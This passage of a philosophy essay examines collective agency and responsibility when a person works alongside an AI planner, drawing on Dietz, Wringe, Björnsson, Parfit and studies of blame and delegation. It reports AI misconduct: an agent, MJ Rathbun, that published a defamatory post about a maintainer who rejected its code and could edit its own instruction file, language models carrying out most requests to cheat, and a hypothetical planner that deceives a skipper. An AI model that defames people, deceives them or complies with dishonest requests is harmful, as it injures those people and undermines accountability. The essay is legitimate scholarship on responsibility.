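Dietz also says that an inherited reason doesn't add to a personal one if both come from the same feature of the outcome. Otherwise, someone who could either save one swimmer alone or help a friend save another would have more reason to help the friend, merely because that rescue involved cooperation. With the weights used earlier, Ana's brother counts for 5 with her and the strangers for 2. The composite's reason to save the strangers comes from the same two lives, so they still count for 2 with her, not 4. Dietz argues that a group's agent-neutral reasons to do good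 never change what its members ought to do, at least if the other members would agree to any alternative plan.

A group's agent-relative reasons can give its members further reasons. Suppose two people shoot a man, and either bullet would have killed him. Together they hasten his death, though neither does so individually. Dietz thinks the pair has a strong reason not to kill him, from which each shooter inherits a reason not to fire. Similarly, if the composite had promised the strangers a boat, Ana might inherit a reason to keep that promise, in addition to her reason to save two lives. She ought to leave her brother only if the inherited reason weighs more than 3 for her. Dietz leaves open how strong inherited reasons are.

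*Dietz on Group-Based Reasons* (Jedenheim Edling 2019) uses a similar shooting case to object to this principle. Suppose you will certainly shoot. If I hold my fire, then as a pair, one of us shoots and the other doesn't. The pair has a reason against that combination, because the victim would have lived if neither of us had fired. Since the pair will carry out that combination if I hold my fire, Dietz's principle gives me a reason against holding my fire, which is absurd. The principle also gives me a reason against shooting, and the two may cancel out, but I shouldn't have any reason against holding my fire in the first place.

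One could revise the principle so that I compare only the combinations still open to me, given what you will do. This gives the right result in the shooting case, but not in the case of the million lives. There, if you do A, the revised principle implies that I inherit a reason to do A as well. But as Jedenheim Edling points out, the pair has no reason for both of us to do A, so I cannot inherit one.

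A better repair might use Jedenheim Edling's own observation that my holding fire contributes nothing to the death. Perhaps a member inherits a reason against doing her part only if that part contributes to what is wrong with the group's act. If the planner will deceive a skipper whatever Ana does, she would have no inherited reason to stop updating the tide tables, unless the deception relied on them.

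### Duties that give way

Some philosophers put the question in terms of duties. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, describes two people whose office roof is starting to collapse. One understands roofs but can't use email, and the other can use email but knows nothing about roofs. Together they have a duty to warn the right person before somebody is hurt. If they swapped skills, their individual duties would swap too, but their shared duty would stay the same. Wringe concludes that the shared duty explains the individual ones.

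On Wringe's account, a group's overall duty gives each member a duty to do her part, provided that the others are reasonably likely to do theirs and that her contribution won't make success less likely. Other considerations can defeat this duty. Wringe uses this point to answer Copp's examples of committees that fail in their duty although no member fails in hers. He argues that the members did have duties to contribute, but other considerations outweighed them.

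An outweighed duty still has some force. If Ana sends the boat to her brother, she should at least ask every other vessel in the area to look for the strangers. She would have some reason to do that anyway, but if the composite had promised them a boat, she might also owe them an explanation, which a passer-by with a radio would not owe.

Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, reasons in the other direction, from what members may refuse to what the group must do. In his example, fifteen children are playing on air mattresses near a beach when the wind turns and carries them out to sea. Three of them have a parent on the beach. Each parent could swim out and rescue one child, but any two could launch a lifeboat and rescue all fifteen. It seems clear that the three adults are obligated to save all the children. As with the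 burning building, they would have this obligation even if each refused to help.

Now suppose the lifeboat looks leaky. This is the risky rescue from the previous section. No parent has to attempt it, so the group has no obligation to carry it out. He explains both verdicts by what would happen if the members cared as much as morality can demand. Parents who cared that much would certainly launch a sound boat, but they might not launch a leaky one.

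If this is right, and Ana may refuse to abandon her brother, the composite has no obligation to save the strangers, so no such obligation can conflict with her reasons. But Björnsson developed the account for loose groups like the parents on the beach. He thinks an institution can have obligations of its own if it comes close to being a moral agent, and the composite might qualify. Dietz's argument would be unaffected either way, because it concerns reasons rather than obligations.

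Collins and Lawford-Smith consider an argument that a member's own duties should come first. Suppose a woman has given as much to charity as anyone could reasonably ask, and her state then taxes her to pay for foreign aid. She has now paid twice for the same kind of duty. To prevent this, one might hold that a group may ask its members only for what they can still reasonably give after doing their own duties.

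Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that the answer depends on the stakes. If Ana has promised to meet a friend for lunch and the composite needs her for a search, she should postpone the lunch. If her brother is drowning and the composite needs her to finish an inventory, she should help him first. When every member has something more important to do, the group either has no duty or has an excuse for not fulfilling it.

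This is compatible with Dietz's claim that nobody can weigh the composite's reasons against Ana's. Ana is comparing two of her own duties, one as a sister and one as a member of the composite. So she should take the composite's conclusion into account, but it doesn't bind her as her own conclusion does.

### When everyone looks after their own

In the dispatch case, Ana's brother is worse off if she does what the composite ought to do. Derek Parfit described a more surprising case, in which everyone gives priority to the people close to them and those same people end up worse off as a result. He called this an each–we dilemma.

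Suppose Ana is looking after her brother, and the coastguard has put the planner in charge of a trawler crew. Ana's equipment is nearer the trawler and the planner's is nearer her brother, so each can give either 1 unit of help to their own charge or 2 units to the other's.

| | Planner helps the crew | Planner helps the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Ana helps her brother | Brother 1, crew 1 | Brother 3, crew 0 |
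| Ana helps the crew | Brother 0, crew 3 | Brother 2, crew 2 |

Whatever the planner does, the brother gets one unit more if Ana helps him. The crew likewise gets one unit more if the planner helps them. If both agents follow a principle that tells each to favour its own charge, each charge gets 1 unit, but if both disobey it, each charge gets 2. An agent-neutral principle of giving as much help as possible avoids the problem, because it tells each agent to give 2 units rather than 1.

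As Blomberg and Petersson report, Parfit thought common-sense morality needs an exception for these cases, under which we should all do what would better achieve everyone's aims, provided enough others do too. He saw this as a step towards a more agent-neutral morality.

Michael Bacharach's version of team reasoning suggests a different solution. If Ana and the planner each ask what they should do together, they will choose the outcome in which each charge gets 2, and Ana will help the crew. She can still care more about her brother than about the crew, because the joint plan is better for him too.

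Knowing what the planner will do wouldn't by itself lead Ana to the same choice. In the burning building, Agnetha could decide what to do as an individual once she saw Benny running to the second room. But if Ana saw the planner's drone heading for her brother, he would still be better off if she helped him too.

Team reasoning doesn't settle whether Ana ought to think as part of a team. Bacharach suggested that seeing how much their interests depend on each other prompts people to do so, though Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that has tested this. Even if he was right, what prompts someone to think as "we" may not justify it.

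Blomberg and Petersson doubt that anything could justify, from a neutral position, favoring the individual's point of view over the group's or the reverse. In one of their cases, Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone, or they can save three others together. Suppose morality lets each of them give extra weight to saving a child personally. Then Agnetha may save the one child if she asks what she should do, but ought to help save the three if she asks what the two of them should do. Blomberg and Petersson think there is no final answer to whether she may save the one. They interpret the paralysis Dietz describes as switching between these two points of view.

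José Luis Bermúdez thinks fairness can be appreciated from both points of view. Blomberg and Petersson reply that fairness is irrelevant to cases like the burning building, where the rescuers want the same thing. It does seem relevant to the each–we dilemma. If Ana lets the planner give her brother 2 units while she gives the crew nothing, she is taking advantage of the arrangement at the crew's expense, and she can see this without thinking of herself and the planner as "we".

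Neither fairness nor team reasoning helps much in the original dispatch case, because cooperating there gets Ana's brother no help and he drowns. In the each–we dilemma, cooperating gets him 2 units of help instead of 1.

### A partner with no side of its own

Any member of a human group might have a child or a brother somewhere else, but a planner's designers can build it without loyalties. It would then have nothing to weigh against the composite's aims and would never face Ana's conflict.

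This doesn't solve the each–we dilemma. Suppose the planner has no special concern for the trawler crew and gives as much help as it can. It will send its drone to Ana's brother, because it can do more good there. If Ana also helps him, he gets 3 units and the crew gets nothing. Her reason to favour her brother is as strong as before, and the planner, the only agent that would have put the crew first, no longer does so.

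The planner's lack of a standpoint may matter more on Björnsson's view. If morality can't demand that the planner care about anyone, what the composite must do depends on how much care morality can demand of Ana, given what the planner will reliably do. The composite then couldn't have an obligation that required Ana to do something she is permitted to refuse. But that is because she is the only member with reasons of her own for refusing, and she still has to choose where the boat goes.

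The designers could also make the planner defer to Ana whenever the two disagree. That would end the conflict, but the composite would no longer be a separate agent, since the procedure would then be Ana's.

A more useful change would be to give the planner a chart of the reef, so that it could guide the crew itself. Ana's role would no longer be necessary, and the composite could intend to save the strangers while she intended to save her brother. If there were a second boat, she could take it and end the conflict. With only one boat, she and the composite would be opposed, like Antigone and Creon. Ana could try to divert the boat without confusion about her own intentions, but she and the composite would still want it in different places.

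### Switching it off

A person can usually leave a planner much more easily than a family or a country. Ana could close the program at two in the morning, take over the boat, and say that the composite no longer existed and so owed the strangers nothing.

Wringe raises a related problem for Tracy Isaacs's view that a group that could become an agent, but hasn't yet, has only potential obligations. He objects that its members could then lighten their own moral burden simply by making sure the group never became an agent, and he finds it implausible that they may do this. It seems at least as implausible that Ana may escape a duty by dissolving a group that already exists, which would be like a lifeguard resigning when he sees someone in trouble.

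Closing the program wouldn't remove Ana's other reasons either. The strangers' lives would still count for 2 with her. If the composite had promised them a boat, they would still be waiting for it, and Ana would have made sure it didn't come. She may still be right to go to her brother, but that would be because of what she owes him, and she would be just as right with the program running.

She might instead keep the composite and change its procedure to give her brother more weight. That would change where the composite sent the boat, but not where it ought to send the boat, unless she had a good reason for the change that also applied to other people's brothers. If she made the change after hearing who was in the water, she probably wouldn't have such a reason.

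Planning for the conflict in advance makes a difference. If Ana had resigned a month earlier because she knew she could never put strangers before her family, nobody could complain that she had abandoned those strangers. The station could also decide in advance that a coordinator with a relative in the water must hand over to a colleague on call, much as a judge withdraws from a relative's case. Ana would then be free to look for her brother, and the composite could carry on without her.

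Such a rule would spare most coordinators the choice. But it works only if somebody is on call, and at a small station there will be nights when nobody is. The people who write the rule therefore have to decide whether a coordinator who can't be replaced may put her own family first. No rule can save everyone with one boat, but they can discuss the question calmly, without knowing whose brother will be in danger.

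## Does treating the composite as the agent excuse the person?

Suppose the yacht skipper whom the planner sent away with a false message asks Ana why she lied to him. She answers that she didn't, that the dispatch desk had a duty not to deceive him and broke it, and that he should complain to the desk. Her answer illustrates the main practical objection to counting composites as agents. If the duty belongs to the composite, the person in it can say that she never broke one, and the only other member is a program that nobody can shame or punish.

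Ana's answer confuses the claim that the composite has a duty in addition to hers with the claim that it has a duty instead of hers. If the desk's duty is additional, she may have broken her own as well, just as convicting a haulage company does not acquit the driver. The desk's guilt clears her only if the duty is the desk's instead of hers.

The rule that every agent ought not to lie supports the first claim, since it applies to the composite if the composite is an agent, and to Ana if she is one. The second claim requires a further premise, perhaps that a lie can have only one liar. But when a press officer knowingly gives out a false figure, both the officer and the company have lied. Rovane's idea that Ana becomes a smaller agent when she joins the desk might also support the second claim, but only for someone who finds that idea credible.

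Some duties do belong to the composite alone. Suppose the desk promised the trawler skipper a call, and Ana started work there afterwards. She has promised him nothing, but as a member she would still have some duty to help keep the promise. If she sat beside the radio at six and ignored it, he could complain about that.

An additional duty also doesn't make Ana guilty whenever the composite is. When a committee's false screen led the planner to deceive the man in the dinghy, she had a good excuse because she didn't know what the planner was telling him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: the person's action helped to cause the outcome, she could have known the possible consequences, and she was free to act differently. Someone who doesn't meet one of these conditions has an excuse whether or not a composite exists, and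 none of the conditions depends on whether another agent is also responsible.

### The dial

A bad excuse can still do harm if people act on it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

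The first study divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and each of the other three used a different way of instructing a machine to report for them.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
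| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, of 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, but everyone else could choose whether to use the machine. About half of those with the choice used it, and their honesty varied in almost the same way.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without telling it how. Someone who writes a rule has to put the lie into words ("if the roll is 2, report 6"), while someone who turns a dial doesn't. This explanation fits the fall from 75% to 15%. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95% to 75%, and the explanation doesn't account for it, because the people who wrote dishonest rules had spelled out every false report.

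Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The main findings held when the researchers compared the average roll reported instead, and changing the labels on the dial made little difference. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than the 15% figure, and we shouldn't assume that the other 85% all set out to cheat.

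In a third study, 390 people gave their instructions in ordinary language, as Ana does with her planner. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from human assistants. Across this study and a similar one about tax, human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, but the language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll study and 60% in the tax study. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones. A refusal gives the person a chance to reconsider her request, which she doesn't get if a machine complies.

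The participants and their machines were nothing like a composite agent, since they never discussed or settled anything together. Any cheating was also clearly the participant's. The participant chose how much to lie by setting the dial, which fixed the total the machine would report. The machine then altered rolls at random until it reached that total. If Ana had a dial that ran from "give accurate positions" to "get vessels where they are needed" and turned it to the second setting, her excuse to the skipper would be no better.

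### Whom other people blame

Observers seem less ready to accept the excuse than one might fear. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged a morally significant mistake by a team of two when it was unclear which member was responsible. They assigned more responsibility to a human when the teammate was an AI system than when the teammate was another human. This was true for both minor and serious harms, and when participants imagined themselves as the human in the team.

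A larger role for the AI system has the opposite effect. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. Participants then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI system were, from 1 to 7.

| What the AI system did | Human's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
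|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the human could revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the human checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

From the first version to the last, the AI system's rating rose by 2.77 and the human's fell by 1.69. This suggests that participants were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two, although a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. Liu and Li also warn that the versions differed in several ways. Participants may have sensibly blamed the reviewer less because the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to intervene as the AI system did more.

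The two findings are compatible. Ana might get more blame for a mistake made with the planner than for one made with a colleague, but that blame might decrease the more the planner had done. Blame probably also depends on what the AI system did, not just how much. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told the other to make money, and the second decided to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether human or AI, than on the one that gave the vague order.

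People also judge differently when the mistake is really theirs. In an experiment described in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and blame it for wrong ones. Asking them to reflect on how they had relied on it reduced this bias. Participants in the team studies who took the human's part may have been harder on themselves because they were only imagining a mistake.

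### Who feels in control?

Ana might sincerely feel she did not send the message. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, studied this kind of feeling in 46 students, who used motorised arms to move a cursor and press one of two virtual buttons. Each student sometimes controlled the cursor alone. At other times, the cursor was halfway between the student's position and that of a partner, who was either another student or a computer. The students rated, from −3 to 3, how much they felt they were intentionally pressing the button. The average rating was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer.

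The computer chose a button at random and never switched, and the motor pulled the student's hand along. Students who felt they weren't in charge were therefore largely right, and a more responsive computer might have produced a different result. With human partners, the students who led the movement were more likely to feel in control than those who followed.

Woolford and Suzuki also asked students to estimate the delay between pressing the button and hearing a tone. Psychologists often treat a shorter estimate as an indirect sign that someone feels in control. The average estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the two measures of the same feeling gave different results.

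Giving an order seems to weaken the feeling too. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports two studies in which people who instructed a computer lacked the immediate, unreflective sense of having acted themselves. It concludes that we can't rely on instinct to make people take responsibility for what follows from their instructions. Better performance may make the problem worse. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), when a robot took more control, users did better at a task but felt less in control.

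None of these results establishes whether Ana is responsible. As *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out, people can feel in control when they are not, and can play a central part without feeling in control. An official who signs fifty eviction orders from a computer's list may feel that she has only done paperwork, even though fifty families lost their homes because she signed. Blame ratings don't settle the matter either, because people who blame Ana more because her partner is a program may have noticed that only she could have understood what was at stake, or they may just want somebody to blame.

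We criticise the ways people assign blame. If most people blamed whoever stood nearest to an accident, for example, we would tell them to stop. This counts against the objection that facts about our blaming practices are relevant because responsibility depends on them.

The findings do bear on what Ana should do beforehand. If she knows that people become careless about what they hand over, she has a reason to give the planner precise instructions and read its log. A man who drives home drunk can't excuse himself by saying that drink made him feel able to drive, because he knew before the party that it would. Experiments can also show whether an excuse is realistic. If hardly any coordinator could spot a false position among a hundred messages an hour, it would be unfair to blame Ana for missing one, though it might be fair to blame whoever gave her the job.

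### The adult who planned the robbery

In 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. Later that year a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck. Tesla replied that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses these crashes to argue that people remain responsible for what such machines do. He grants that the cars are limited agents, since they pursue a destination and follow traffic rules. But people set their goals, supervise them and can stop them, so he thinks the cars act in collaboration with people rather than independently.

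Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult planned the robbery and will step in if anything goes wrong. They rob the bank together, but the adult is the one we hold responsible, so acting with the child does not excuse the adult.

Nyholm would find the responsible person in other cases by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who understands roughly how it works. These are good questions, but they don't depend on calling the arrangement a collaboration, since the adult would be just as responsible if he had trained a dog to fetch the money.

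The questions can also point to different people. Nyholm admits that it is hard to say who is most responsible when a car's owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer decides how the car drives. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about a responsibility gap are still justified in such cases, because the people involved may not be collaborating at all. Ana's planner is such a case if she decides where the boat goes and a supplier she has never met decides how the planner words its messages.

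### A share that nobody takes

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, is more concerned with how people come to think they are not responsible. One example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find, track and shoot a target by itself. Its makers require a human operator to enter a password and then give the command to fire. But an operator who approves every target the turret selects may come to see herself as carrying out its instructions. Erskine calls the result "misplaced responsibility".

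Treating the composite as the agent can seem to excuse the operator in two ways. She may think that the duty to spare civilians has passed to the turret, or that she and the turret share it, so that less of it falls on her. Erskine replies to the second thought that responsibility need not shrink when agents share it. If two people trap a man in a burning room by holding the door shut, each is fully responsible for his death. And a turret is not a moral agent, so it cannot take on a share of the operator's responsibility.

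Erskine's warning applies only to some composites, because Erskine counts most states and some international organisations as moral agents. A dispatch desk with a settled procedure and built-in human moral judgement might qualify too. A partnership that lasts one evening is more like "the international community", which Erskine describes as convenient to blame because it can't act as a unit.

Ana's excuse also has a respectable version. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a bargain between civil servants and the state. An official gives up much of her discretion and in return bears little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. This works because the people above her answer for the rules, and in a democracy they ultimately answer to voters. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility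 disappears an "ethics sink". They argue that ethics sinks result from how people design institutions and technology, so using AI doesn't make them inevitable. By that standard, Ana could fairly tell a crewman that the launch rule sent him out, provided somebody at the station answers for that rule.

### "You respond, dont ask me"

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. At first nobody knew who had set up the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh warned that hiring, journalism and law all rest on the assumption that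 we can trace an action to an individual.

The operator later came forward anonymously. A further post by Shambaugh, also in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator's account. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it mentioned that somebody had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied asking for the attack or reading it before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down, but the agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without instructions, 20% likely that the operator had directed it and 5% likely that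 a human had only pretended to be an AI agent. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's parting words to the agent, "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". It is hard to find the composite that this "we" suggests. The operator could overrule the agent at any time and mostly didn't look at what it was doing, so the two had no procedure for deciding anything together. Even with such a procedure, the operator would still have had a duty not to release an agent likely to defame people.

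Most of Nyholm's questions point to the operator, who started the agent and could have stopped it. But if the agent decided on the attack by itself, the robbery is a poor comparison. A closer one is a child who is sent to rake leaves and breaks a neighbour's window while the adult is indoors. Nyholm also argues that someone who chooses to use equipment they know to be dangerous and unpredictable is responsible for the harm it does, and this argument fits the case better. The operator might say that nobody could have expected the attack. That excuse has some force for the first day, but not for the next five, because by then the operator had heard about the post.

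As Erskine's account shows, the "we" wrongly presents a program as a partner that can take some of the blame. The agent's good intentions, if it had any, can't reduce what the operator owes Shambaugh. But the account gives no way to divide responsibility among the people involved, including those who built the agent's software and the companies whose models it ran on.

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, wrote about the same incident in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). He fears that granting AI agents personhood would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set it up to do. He proposes "authorized agency" instead, which has four parts:

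- The authority envelope sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask.
- The human-of-record is a publicly named person who authorised the envelope and answers for the agent even if it goes outside it.
- Interrupt authority is that person's right to pause or disable the agent without suffering a penalty for it.
- The answerability chain is a record that lets others trace an action back to the person who authorised it.

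Under this scheme, the operator might have allowed the agent to blog about code but not about people, and required it to ask for help when a maintainer turned it down. Shambaugh would have known from the start whom to contact. The named owner would have had to answer for the post whether the agent wrote it unprompted or the operator ordered it, so nobody would have needed to work out first which was more likely.

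The odds still matter for blame, because ordering an attack is much worse than failing to prevent one. Being answerable should therefore mean explaining what happened, taking the post down, apologising and making up for the harm. How much blame the owner deserves is a separate question. The scheme resembles Floridi's faultless responsibility in this respect, except that one named person has to answer rather than everyone in the network. It also works whether or not we count the owner and the agent as a composite, which makes it more useful than Nyholm's or Erskine's account when somebody needs an answer quickly.

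It is easy to evade, however. MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. Someone like that won't volunteer a name, so websites would have to demand one before letting an agent post. An organisation might also name a junior employee with no real power over the system. Schiavi rules this out by requiring the owner to have real authority, but somebody would have to check that they do.

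Suppose Ana is the human-of-record for the planner during her shift. When the skipper complains, she can truthfully say that she didn't write the message or know about it. She still has to find out why the planner sent it, tell him, and make sure it doesn't happen again. If the cause is a setting that only the supplier can see or change, the station has named the wrong person as human-of-record.
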